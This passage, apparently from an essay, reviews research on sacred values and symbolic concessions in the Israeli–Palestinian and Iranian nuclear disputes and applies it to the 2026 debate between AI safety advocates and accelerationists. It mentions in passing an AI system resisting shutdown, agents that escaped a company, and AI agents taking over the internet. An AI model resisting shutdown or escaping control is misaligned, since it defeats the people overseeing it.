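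Participants who had read about the money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, an attempt to reaffirm a value after merely thinking about a trade that violates it. They acknowledge that the story may instead have made people notice how short of resources medicine is.

Another of their experiments, with student political activists, produced the finding about libertarians and taboo trade-offs that Iyer and colleagues cite. The libertarian group had only 12 members, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. In their written comments, the libertarians directed most of their anger at people who invent harms to third parties to justify regulation, which is roughly how some accelerationists see safety advocates.

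### One peace deal in three versions

Tetlock's participants had no personal connection to Robert's hospital. Ginges, Atran and colleagues ran similar experiments in surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students living in the West Bank and Gaza (*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, 2007). Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

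All the participants opposed the compromises in question. To find those who held the disputed issue sacred, the researchers asked participants whether compromise could ever be permissible if it benefited their people enough. Those who ruled it out were moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees on the right of return. The rest could imagine accepting compromise in extreme circumstances.

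Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. One of the deals shown to the students was about East Jerusalem.

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Compromise alone | A Jewish state of Israel and a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| With a material incentive | The same, and Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
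| With a symbolic concession | The same, and Israel formally declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The declaration adds nothing material, because the compromise already includes a Palestinian state in the West Bank. But it requires Israel to give up something many Israelis hold sacred, so both sides lose something sacred.

The other deals followed the same pattern. Settlers read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and in one version the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for a century. Another deal promised settlers a life of peace and prosperity without terrorism instead of money.

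### What the incentives and concessions did

Settlers and students who were not absolutists responded to the incentives as an economist would expect. Those who read the improved deal were less angry and less inclined to support violence against it than those who read the compromise alone. Among absolutists, the incentive increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition, which researchers call the backfire effect. It appeared in every experiment with students and settlers, and the absolutists among the refugees showed it too.

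The settlers' reaction to the promise of peace is the most surprising of these results, because peace is the purpose of the treaty, whereas a person might resent a cheque as a bribe. Ginges and colleagues think any added benefit makes it more obvious that someone is weighing a sacred thing against an ordinary one.

Symbolic concessions had the reverse effect. Absolutists in all three groups were less angry when the adversary also gave up something sacred. Settlers and refugees also expected less support for violence on their own side. Ginges and colleagues report no such fall among the students. This is an important gap, because they chose to study students partly on the grounds that most Palestinian suicide bombers had been student members of Hamas.

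The article reports the size of the effect in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An "intense" reaction is one at least one standard deviation above the average. The last column below assumes that 30% of absolutists would have had the reaction without the concession. This figure is only an illustration, because the article gives no such percentage.

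| Absolutists | Reaction | Odds multiplied by | Share if 30% reacted this way before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Intense anger and disgust at the deal | 0.518 | 18% |
| Settlers | Intense support for a violent response | 0.25 | 10% |
| Refugees | Joy at hearing of a suicide attack | 0.519 | 18% |

For the students, a share of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.518 gives odds of 0.22, which correspond to a share of 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or about 18%. The drop in percentage points depends heavily on the starting share. If 60% had been intensely angry, the same factor would lower the share to 44%, and if 10% had been, to about 5%.

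These changes are large compared with the 1 to 4 points that most climate messages produced, and they occurred among the people least open to compromise. Small shifts can also matter in a close contest. Ginges and colleagues note that Hamas won 57% of the seats in the 2006 Palestinian election with 44% of the vote, against 41% for its main rival, Fatah.

The participants who read about the concession were calmer, but they were no more confident that the deal would succeed than people who read the compromise alone. Their calm therefore did not come from thinking the concession made peace more likely. Ginges and colleagues conclude that absolutists want losses to be fair, and that the losses they count are of sacred things.

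However, the experiments measured how strongly people opposed a deal, and an absolutist who is a little less angry about losing Jerusalem may still vote against any leader who gives it up.

### What Israeli and Palestinian leaders told the researchers

Members of the team later put similar trade-offs to leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories, in February 2007 interviews reported in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007). Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added large-scale American aid to the offer, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land and somebody had to do something about that.

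Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said he would seriously consider a two-state solution if all the main Palestinian factions, including Hamas, recognised a Jewish state. He said they would have to mean it and change their textbooks, and he also wanted the border moved so that Israel's main airport would be out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

Both men treated the symbolic concession as a condition for starting to bargain, and still expected to bargain over houses, land and security afterwards. In the surveys, by contrast, the concession alone reduced opposition. The men's position makes sense, since a leader has to live with the terms. But the interviews are weak evidence of what either would have done. Politicians speaking for publication have good reasons to present themselves as principled and reasonable, and Hamas never met Netanyahu's condition, so nobody learned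 whether he was sincere.

Atran and colleagues tried to arrange a real exchange. In May 2007 they proposed that Hamas renounce an article of its covenant that relies on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and that Israel renounce the old Zionist slogan about "a land without people". Each side would have given up a falsehood and kept all its territorial claims. Civil strife in Gaza ended the discussions.

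Ariel Sharon, the prime minister who removed Israeli settlers from Gaza, scolded them for wasting money and endangering soldiers. According to a member of the US National Security Council, he later came to think that he should have called them Zionist heroes making another sacrifice. Praise would have required almost nothing from him, but the story is second-hand, and nobody knows how the settlers would have responded.

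### Weaknesses of the 2007 experiments

The deals were hypothetical, though Ginges and colleagues made them resemble proposals that politicians in the region often discuss, which is an improvement on stories about Johnny and the hospital. But a participant who rejected $1 billion a year could feel incorruptible without giving anything up. The reactions were also self-reported, and settlers and refugees rated how much violence others in their group would support, not what they would do themselves.

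Many of the tests were one-tailed, meaning that the researchers counted only changes in the direction they had predicted. This halves the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. It makes little difference to most of the results, because their p-values would stay under the usual threshold of 0.05 even if doubled. The exception is the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence, where the one-tailed p-value was about 0.06, just missing the threshold even on the more lenient test.

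The odds for settlers in the table come from a separate analysis of intense support only, and that result was statistically significant. The p-value printed beside it is 0.003, but the test statistic implies about 0.009, a small error that doesn't change the conclusion.

The choice of results is a bigger concern. Ginges and colleagues ran two experiments in each survey and recorded several reactions. As examples, they gave the odds for a different reaction in each group. Psychologists seldom preregistered their analyses in 2007, so readers cannot tell whether the other reactions would have looked as strong.

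Dividing the samples also left fewer people in each comparison than in the full samples, with roughly 90 to 140 absolutists reading each version of a deal. These absolutists were randomly assigned a version, so it is reasonable to attribute the increase in anger to the incentive. But being an absolutist was not randomly assigned. Absolutists may also have been more religious or more suspicious of the enemy, and either could explain why they reacted differently from everyone else.

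A remark in a later article casts more doubt on the division. In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (2013), Sheikh, Ginges and Atran summarise their previous studies and mention that material incentives to give up the right of return had backfired even among people who did not class it as sacred. They attribute this to the right's central place in the Palestinian movement from its beginning, which may make it sacred to the community whatever an individual says. If so, a negotiator cannot rely on one survey question to predict who will take offence at an offer.

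Some of the concessions may also have had practical value. One deal asked Palestinians to give up any claim to a right of return. Israel would not have admitted refugees even without this concession, but a settler might reasonably think that ending the claim would prevent future demands. The declaration about the West Bank is a purer test of a symbolic gesture, because the deal already transferred the land.

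### Whether sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred"

Some researchers suspect that people who say they would never trade a value would do so for a high enough price, or if they could avoid noticing the trade. On this view the values are "pseudo-sacred", and the refusal is partly a pose. A strong logical argument for this view is that a parent who truly gave a child's safety infinite value would spend every hour and penny on tiny reductions in risk, and no parent does.

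In experiments reported in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) found that some people gave up their absolute positions after being asked to think of counterexamples. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, writes that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

*Attending to Moral Values*, a review by Iliev, Sachdeva, Medin and colleagues, describes a study of people who rejected any market in human organs. Participants learned that sales would take place only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor patients would get help to pay for transplants, and that poverty would not force anyone to sell. After that, 40% dropped their absolute opposition.

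Ginges and colleagues reply that most earlier research used American students and unrealistic scenarios, and that people easily abandon a value that plays no part in their lives. Their own participants were defending homes and holy places. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, draw the opposite lesson from the same limitation. They expect deference to sacred values to decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

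The 2007 experiments do not settle this disagreement because the participants' choices had no consequences, even though the issues were of the highest importance to them. A decisive test would need absolutists to turn down real money or accept a real loss, which researchers can hardly arrange in a war zone. But large numbers of people have died for causes, so at least some sacred values are sincerely held. It is less clear how many of the 46% of settlers who chose the absolute answer would stick to it under pressure.

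Iliev and colleagues take the middle position that the values are real but people apply them differently depending on what they are attending to. In one set of experiments, they asked whether it was less wrong for a forbidden act to happen once than twice. Only 38% of the responses from people with absolute values distinguished between the two amounts of harm. When the researchers asked the logically equivalent question of whether it was worse for the act to happen twice than once, 84% did.

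Other results of this kind may be fragile. Medin and a colleague found that people with absolute values could be more willing than others to accept a harmful trade-off if the questions drew attention to the outcomes, but other researchers failed to replicate this online.

For a negotiator, the two sets of findings are more compatible than the word "pseudo-sacred" suggests, because in both, people softened when the terms changed in a way that mattered to them morally. In the organ study, people were won over by lives saved and protection for the poor, which addressed their moral objection directly, and not by a higher price. Ginges and colleagues found that a bigger payment made absolutists angrier, while a moral loss on the other side calmed them.

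### Iran's nuclear programme

The best-documented later test concerned Iran's nuclear programme, a much newer issue than Jerusalem. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, recruited Iranians online and asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. About 14% said Iran should not stop its energy programme however great the benefits, and 13% said the same of weapons.

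In every version of the deal, both Iran and Israel surrendered their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened more sanctions if it refused. The payment and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers analyzed them together. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, both made the deal less popular and led participants to predict more anger among Iranians. People who didn't hold it sacred responded similarly to all versions. Accounting for how misleading participants found the deal did not change the results, which counts against the idea that large offers backfire only because they look like a trick.

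Neither the payment nor the threat made any difference for nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect energy with national sovereignty and respect, and their participants did rate it higher on both. But a direct comparison of the two experiments did not reliably show that the backfire was specific to energy (p = 0.07 for anger and 0.55 for approval). Only 75 people held weapons sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect among them. The evidence that approval for the energy deal fell was also weak (p = 0.04, one-tailed), although the rise in predicted anger was clearer.

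The sample was 83% male, and about three quarters of those asked about energy had a degree. Many lived abroad, and sacred values were more common inside Iran, especially in rural provinces, so the true proportion in the country was probably higher than 14%. However, when a smaller pilot study found that 11% held the programme sacred, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, criticised coverage that treated this fringe as a reason to rule out material incentives altogether.

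The centre's criticism has some force. A government can sign a deal that a seventh of its people find outrageous, depending on who those people are. Dehghani and colleagues found that people who held the nuclear programme sacred were closer to the regime, which would make them harder to ignore. Iran nevertheless accepted limits on the programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement allowed it to continue enriching uranium, so the two sides may have bargained only over the parts of the issue that were not sacred.

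The Iranian study also suggests that an issue can become sacred within a few decades, or perhaps faster when leaders talk about it in religious or national terms. This matters for the AI dispute, which is still young.

### Replications and the period since October 2023

Sheikh and colleagues list further replications of the backfire effect in Indonesia, on Islamic law, and in India, on Kashmir and on a mosque that Hindus and Muslims both claimed. But members of the same small network of researchers ran these studies, often using the same question to identify sacred values. Nobody appears to have tested the effect the way Voelkel and colleagues tested climate messages, with a large sample, a plan fixed in advance and a team that had not discovered it. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner, working separately in Zurich, examined how people feel about taboo and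 tragic trade-offs. They found that how difficult a choice seems and how upsetting it is do not go together, which fits their idea that sacred values can make a decision easier by ruling out one option. This supports Tetlock's theory, but the study did not test peace deals.

Sheikh and colleagues also interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 Palestinians and report that those who held an issue sacred were less swayed by what others thought of it, and less open to ways out of the conflict that would benefit them personally. If that is right, an opponent who learns that most of their own side has softened its position may not do the same.

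The survey's measure also cannot single out a special group of devoted people, because between 78% and 91% of participants gave the absolute answer on each value, including fairness and protecting the family. When participants ranked the values by importance, those they held sacred came only half a place higher, on average, than the others.

The war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023 makes it even harder to know how far the old results apply. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent article from the same research programme, repeats the warning that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, and argues that businesslike negotiation would probably fail in conflicts like this one, but it relies on earlier experiments. Nobody appears to have tested the three versions of a deal on Israelis and Palestinians again since the war began.

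The effect could have changed in either direction. People who have lost relatives may want that loss acknowledged more than they want anything money can buy, which would make a symbolic concession more valuable. They may also be insulted that an enemy offers words after so many deaths, or not believe those words. In the 2007 surveys, participants only had to imagine that the other side had made the concession. With a real one, they would have to decide whether people they distrust were sincere.

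## Choosing a symbolic concession in the AI dispute

In the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, symbolic concessions calmed the absolutists, while everyone else responded sensibly to an ordinary bargain. So before conceding anything in the AI dispute, a speaker should find out whether the other person holds their position as a sacred value.

### Testing whether a position is sacred

A speaker can adapt the question that Ginges and colleagues used to find absolutists. For an accelerationist, it might be "Could it ever be right for a government to stop a company from training a more powerful model, however great the benefit?" For someone who wants a worldwide halt, it would be "Could it ever be right to build superintelligence, however great the benefit?"

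A person who answers "never" may still not hold a sacred value. Many safety advocates would refuse because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving no one to benefit. The speaker can check by asking a safety advocate to imagine that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, or an accelerationist to imagine that it is one in three. If the answer changes, the position rests on an estimate of the risk, and the speaker should bring evidence about it.

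Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. An advocate of a halt would waste a symbolic concession on him, and would do better to argue that China might join an agreement that each side could verify, or that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

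Mowshowitz similarly asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. He credits the request to the blogger Scott Alexander. If Amodei said yes, the remaining disagreement would be about whether other countries would cooperate. Mowshowitz also doubts that Amodei would notice if safe development became impossible, so the promise to stop is weaker than it looks.

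The reader of *What is up with e/acc* who was "deontologically committed" to not banning technology would probably give the same answer at any level of risk. A religious conservative who thinks making a machine superior to humans is wrong in itself might do the same. A symbolic concession suits these people better.

Another sign of a sacred value is that a large offer is less acceptable than a small one. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) describe asking families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. People found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could compensate for a lost wage earner or a demolished house, but a large one suggested that the bomber had died for money. In the AI dispute, a speaker could ask a safety advocate how they would feel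 if a company offered to fund their research on condition that they stopped calling for a halt, and whether ten times the money would make the offer better or worse. The answer needs careful interpretation, because most people would resent a bribe to change their published opinions, whether or not those opinions were sacred.

Nobody appears to have asked either camp questions like these. Even a good survey would probably overcount sacred values, as Sheikh and colleagues' survey seems to have done. The test also applies to one position at a time. An open-source defender might accept safety tests for the largest models given strong enough evidence, but never accept a government ban on publishing code.

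### Atran and Axelrod's advice on sacred values

Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod argue that people hold sacred values firmly but apply them flexibly. Many American conservatives take "Thou shalt not kill" to forbid abortion but permit the death penalty, while many liberals take it to forbid the death penalty but permit abortion. A negotiator can therefore ask the other side to apply a value differently without asking them to abandon it. The table lists their suggestions and possible equivalents in the AI dispute, which they do not discuss.

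| Advice | Atran and Axelrod's example | Possible equivalent in the AI dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Drop outmoded claims | Hamas could disown the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* | Accelerationists stop calling the warnings a hoax |
| Use ambiguity | The US still spoke of "unconditional surrender" in 1945 but let Japan keep its emperor | Both camps endorse "pacing" |
| Shift the context | A Hamas adviser described a truce that both sides could renew for ever without Hamas recognising Israel | A restriction that expires unless Congress renews it |
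| Put one value first for now | Lincoln was willing to postpone emancipation to save the Union | An advocate of a halt supports compulsory testing first |
| Show respect | The US sent table tennis players to China, where they lost match after match | Safety advocates' opponents stop calling them "doomers" |
| Apologise for what you sincerely regret | Germany acknowledged Jewish suffering in 1951 | Someone who called all open-source developers reckless takes it back |
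| Choose whom to hold responsible | In 2008 Israel blamed Fatah as well as Hamas for rockets from Gaza, which Hamas controlled | Critics blame the company whose agents escaped, not everyone who builds AI |

The AI industry has already used ambiguity, perhaps by accident. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the rate at which models become more capable. Musk endorsed him, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Because the word was vague, rivals could agree in public without agreeing about training. Many Israelis suspected that the Hamas truce would be a cover for preparing an attack, and a safety advocate could as easily suspect that companies would keep building more powerful models in private.

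One of Atran and Axelrod's historical notes explains why a smaller version of a proposal may not satisfy an absolutist. After the American colonists objected to the Stamp Act of 1765, the British Parliament tried to calm them with moderate duties but still claimed the right to tax them. In 1768 the colonist John Dickinson argued that the low rates made the taxes more dangerous, because paying them would set a precedent. An accelerationist who thinks governments have no business licensing computation would object to a light licensing law for the same reason. Raising the threshold so that the law covers fewer companies is a material concession that leaves the principle in place. A symbolic concession would be for safety advocates to declare that governments have no general right to license software and that the law is a narrow exception.

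### What a concession needs in order to work

The concession has to touch the other side's core concern, and outsiders often misjudge what that is. Atran and Axelrod's example is the French ban on headscarves in state schools. Most Americans would consider lifting it a trivial gesture to Muslims, but many French people see religious dress in school as an affront to equality. In 2007 Ghazi Hamad, who had been the Palestinian government's spokesman under Hamas, told the researchers that his side's concern was an Israeli apology for what happened to Palestinians in 1948. After that, he said, they could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

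Atran and Axelrod's examples differ on whether a concession must be difficult for the giver. They recommend finding things that matter a great deal to the other side and little to one's own, such as table tennis, which Americans considered a basement game. But Atran and Ginges (2009), in *How Words Could End a War*, write that absolutists were more willing to accept deals in which their enemies made "symbolic but difficult gestures". The two recommendations are compatible if an easy gesture is enough to start talks and a difficult one is needed to show that the giver is sincere. In 2007 Israel's education ministry approved a textbook, for use only by Arab children in Israel, that described the 1948 war as a catastrophe for many Palestinians. Atran and Axelrod thought that teaching the same history to Jewish children would be a more convincing sign of sincerity, but would risk undermining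 part of Zionism's moral story. They also think people can acknowledge another side's values only when doing so doesn't compromise their own core values, so the best concession is probably one that makes the giver uncomfortable without betraying those values.

The other side also has to believe the concession. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, apologised to the Iraqi prisoners whom American soldiers had abused at Abu Ghraib, then blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed the apology. Japan repeatedly apologised for its wartime atrocities, but China dismissed the apologies after the Japanese prime minister visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the dead. An imperfect statement can still succeed. In 1951 the German chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged Jewish suffering but claimed that most Germans had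 abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call this half-hearted, but it was enough to begin reconciliation with Israel. The two sides had negotiated the text beforehand, and Germany went on to pay reparations.

Finally, the other side has to match the gesture. At peace talks in Taba, Egypt, in January 2001, Palestinian negotiators demanded that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for the refugees. They played down the demand after Israel showed it was willing to express some responsibility and let a limited number return. Both sides could have built on these gestures, but Israel and the United States were about to change leaders, and the new leaders wanted to revise their rivals' decisions.

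Even a concession that meets these conditions only opens talks with a political leader, as Netanyahu's demands about textbooks and the airport showed. In their newspaper article, Atran and Ginges leave out the airport demand that Atran and colleagues had reported, which makes Netanyahu sound more satisfied with symbols than he was. Someone negotiating over AI should expect a similar answer from an official or a chief executive, who might welcome an acknowledgment and immediately ask what the law would contain.

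Most of this advice rests on historical cases that Atran and Axelrod selected, and other causes were at work in each. The United States and China had strategic reasons to improve relations regardless of the table tennis exchanges, and Israel badly needed Germany's money. The experiments are better evidence that a symbolic concession reduces anger, but they don't show which of these conditions matters most.

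### Concessions that safety advocates could make

A safety advocate could concede, "If governments adopt the pause I want, some people will die of diseases that AI would have cured in time." This addresses a techno-optimist's core concern without changing the proposed pause. It would be a considerable sacrifice for someone who wants a halt, because opponents could quote the sentence for years. The speaker would have to stop there, because adding "but extinction would be worse" would turn the concession into an introduction to their usual argument, much as Rumsfeld's explanation weakened his apology. The concession would mean less to an official who mainly wants to beat China.

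Safety advocates could also admit that some past warnings or demands were mistaken. The obvious candidate is the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. A signatory who now thinks the letter was premature could say so, and accelerationists would have reason to believe the admission because it would embarrass the speaker. But many signatories presumably still think the letter was right and could not sincerely make this concession. It is also less purely symbolic than it seems, because accelerationists can reasonably trust the next warning a little less if the earlier one was a false alarm. The safety advocate should therefore be ready to explain what has changed since.

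Open-source defenders raise the danger of concentrated control more often than any other concern, and others in the industry share that worry. In The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, backs outside auditors but insists that a handful of entities must not control AI. A safety advocate could say that a licensing law leaving three companies in charge of AI would be a failure even if nobody died. The concession would annoy allies who think a few closely watched companies are easier to control than hundreds. It would be more believable from an academic than from an employee of one of the three companies. An open-source defender would probably ask at once which developers the law would exempt, and the advocate would need an answer.

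### Concessions that accelerationists could make

An accelerationist could acknowledge that human extinction would end the progress they want. This addresses the safety side's core concern but concedes almost nothing, because hardly anyone disagrees with it. An e/acc adherent who would be content for machines to continue without us could not say it honestly. Others could make a harder and more useful concession by naming a condition, such as "If an AI system resisted being shut down outside a test, I would support a halt until somebody understood why." Safety advocates would then know what evidence could change the speaker's mind, and could hold the speaker to that commitment.

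The more promising concession is to acknowledge that the other side is sincere. An accelerationist such as Sacks would have to give up a useful accusation, that the warnings are a trick to win favourable rules, but he could still object that those rules would crush small companies, since sincere people can propose harmful laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shows how little of the argument depends on the accusation. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he wants regulation, but he still objects to letting a company with so much money at stake set the pace.

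Safety advocates could easily match this by acknowledging that many accelerationists sincerely want to save lives. Each side could easily tell whether the other meant it by whether they repeated the old accusation. The safety side's deepest concern is survival, not sincerity, so the exchange would probably make talks calmer without changing anyone's position on a law. Even the calming effect is a guess, since nobody has tested it.

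### Amodei's statements of October 2025 and September 2026

Amodei has twice publicly tried to reassure people who want AI to advance quickly. He first did so in a statement on American AI leadership in October 2025, shortly after Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suited it. Amodei praised remarks by Vice President JD Vance and listed the company's work for the government, including a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. He also pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempted smaller developers from its main requirements.

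He appealed to national strength and to fairness for small companies, which are the right values for the administration. But government contracts are good business, and he was defending positions that Anthropic already held, so the statement was a value-matched argument rather than a concession. It did not end the accusation, which Sacks repeated the following September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. This concedes that delay does harm, and does so more vividly than a statistic could. But the concession was weak coming from him, because he has long argued that AI will cure diseases and his company sells AI. It still lost him some goodwill on his own side. Mowshowitz says the "most frustrating" feature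 of Amodei's essays is that they open with AI's great potential.

Amodei also wrote that pausing AI in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. This addressed a real grievance, since accelerationists had been saying for years that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake. But Amodei was conceding on behalf of the people who had signed it. Musk, who was one of them, endorsed the essay without saying publicly whether he now regretted signing.

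The material part was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's internal risk assessors. Anthropic would give up some secrecy and outsiders could embarrass it. But the promise was aimed at people who doubt the company's word, and most accelerationists had not asked for evaluators.

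The slowdown itself was different because Amodei made it depend on other companies and governments acting too. He said that a coordinated approach would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would stay in front if every company slowed down together but lose ground if it slowed down alone, so a unilateral slowdown would be a much more convincing gesture. Amodei could fairly answer that it would also achieve less, since Anthropic's rivals would go on building.

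### How other leaders replied

The next table lists the main replies in the first few days, drawn from The Indian Express, The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's company, replied through its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

| Speaker | Reply | What it cost the speaker |
|---|---|---|
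| Sam Altman | Agreed, promised the same access for evaluators, and said a day later that companies need not wait for legislation | Some secrecy and control |
| Elon Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing obvious |
| Alexandr Wang | Said Meta was devoting a growing share of its effort to alignment, which could limit how fast it scales up | Little, since Meta would decide when to hold back |
| David Sacks | "Go ahead", without new laws | Nothing |
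| Donald Trump | Called the idea a "sick conspiracy" | He conceded nothing |

Only Altman's reply matched Amodei's promise with a commitment of the same kind. On the same day he also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. He may have given up little, because OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027. Musk's company sells data centre capacity to Anthropic, so by supporting Amodei he was also supporting a major customer.

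Sacks's post resembles a concession because he accepted that the companies might have reason to slow down. He also told them that if they did so voluntarily, "you'll buy goodwill for the next conversation". But in the same post he told them to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic, because he thought they feared being sued if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Anyone who wanted his goodwill had to accept the insult first, and he didn't say what the goodwill would consist of.

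The companies met his demand in part. OpenAI had already paused training of its latest model for a little more than two weeks, and Altman agreed that companies could start without new laws. In November Amodei responded to the suspicion about lawsuits by writing, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause. That position could cost Anthropic a lot of money, so it is one of his better concessions. It did not address Sacks's other objection, about small companies and fixed costs.

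Trump had the least reason to respond to any of this. Grech reports that he had already rejected the idea during a visit to Ireland because it would give China an advantage. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman answered Trump indirectly with "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." This matched Trump's love of winning, but it offered him a reward for changing his mind, and his position did not change.

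### How concessions go wrong

People readily treat a gesture as self-interest when the person making it sells the technology in dispute. Amodei's personal stories, his evaluators and his call for legislation all fit Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants rules its competitors cannot afford, but they also fit the theory that Amodei is frightened. A concession can help people decide between these theories only if a company seeking regulatory capture would refuse to make it. Two examples would be keeping full legal liability and supporting rules that apply only to the largest companies. An academic or a retired engineer would face less suspicion of self-interest.

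A gesture that reassures one audience may alarm another. Amodei tried to show Washington that he did not want to give up the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Trump still saw the plan as a gift to Beijing. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Both reactions matter because Amodei's plan eventually needs both governments.

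Speakers also can't make commitments for their camps. When Amodei calls the 2023 pause senseless, advocates of a halt still want one, and an accelerationist who took his word for the whole safety side would soon feel cheated. Israelis had a similar complaint about the Palestine Liberation Organization, which recognised Israel while Fatah, its largest faction, kept a constitution that called for the eradication of the Zionist state. Hamad answered that a party's principles are different from a government's obligations, and that not everything in the Republican Party's platform is American policy. Neither AI camp has a government, so a speaker should claim to speak only for themselves or for the organisation they run. A statement signed by several people from different parts of a camp would carry more weight.

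Atran and Axelrod warn that symbolic gestures provide openings only if consistent actions follow, and this applies even to an individual's concession. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that AI companies were not giving such evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. That reason is understandable, but a critic who suspected that the September promise was for show now has some evidence.

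The speaker's own side may also punish them for a concession. Atran and Axelrod wonder whether apologies contributed to the loss of support for Ehud Barak, the Israeli prime minister who was willing to express regret for the refugees' suffering, and Mohamed Khatami, the Iranian president who said he regretted that Americans' feelings had been hurt. They suggest preparing public opinion first and testing an apology in private or through intermediaries. A safety advocate could show a draft to a few allies, to learn how angry the camp would be, and to one friendly accelerationist, to learn whether the gesture was worth making.

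This preparation can take years. John Alderdice, a mediator in Northern Ireland, told Atran that the two sides there needed nine years of back and forth before they would disown even plainly false claims. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. People who share his worry will not wait nine years for the camps to exchange apologies, but two people who already know each other could exchange small acknowledgments this month.

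## Whether it is honest to argue from values you do not share

The reader who called Geoffrey Miller's speech manipulative had a complaint that applies to many reframed arguments. A safety advocate may talk about liberty mainly because accelerationists care about it, and an accelerationist may talk about saving lives because alignment researchers do. The complaint amounts to a short argument:

1. The speaker offers a reason that does not move them.
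2. The hearer takes it for the speaker's own reason.
3. So the speaker deceives the hearer.

### Whether the speaker really lacks the value

People who reframe an argument often do hold the value they appeal to, but rank it below others. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) asked American liberals to choose a message about the environment for a conservative audience. One participant who picked the patriotic message explained, "While I'm not conservative, it doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either." Similarly, most safety advocates who worry about extinction would also object to being ruled by a machine that nobody could remove, so the argument from liberty is partly their own. They are choosing which of their reasons to mention, like a nurse who tells an interviewer that she wants to help patients and leaves out the salary.

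A speaker can still mislead by choosing a reason that has no influence on their own position. *Motive Matters* gives the example of someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, and who would not oppose it, or not as strongly, without the dislike. If he borrows the fairness argument that others make sincerely, he hides his real motive. An executive does something similar by objecting that a liability law would hurt small companies, if they would drop the objection once the law exempted their own large one. A useful test is whether the speaker would change position if the stated reason turned out to be wrong.

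### What the hearer assumes

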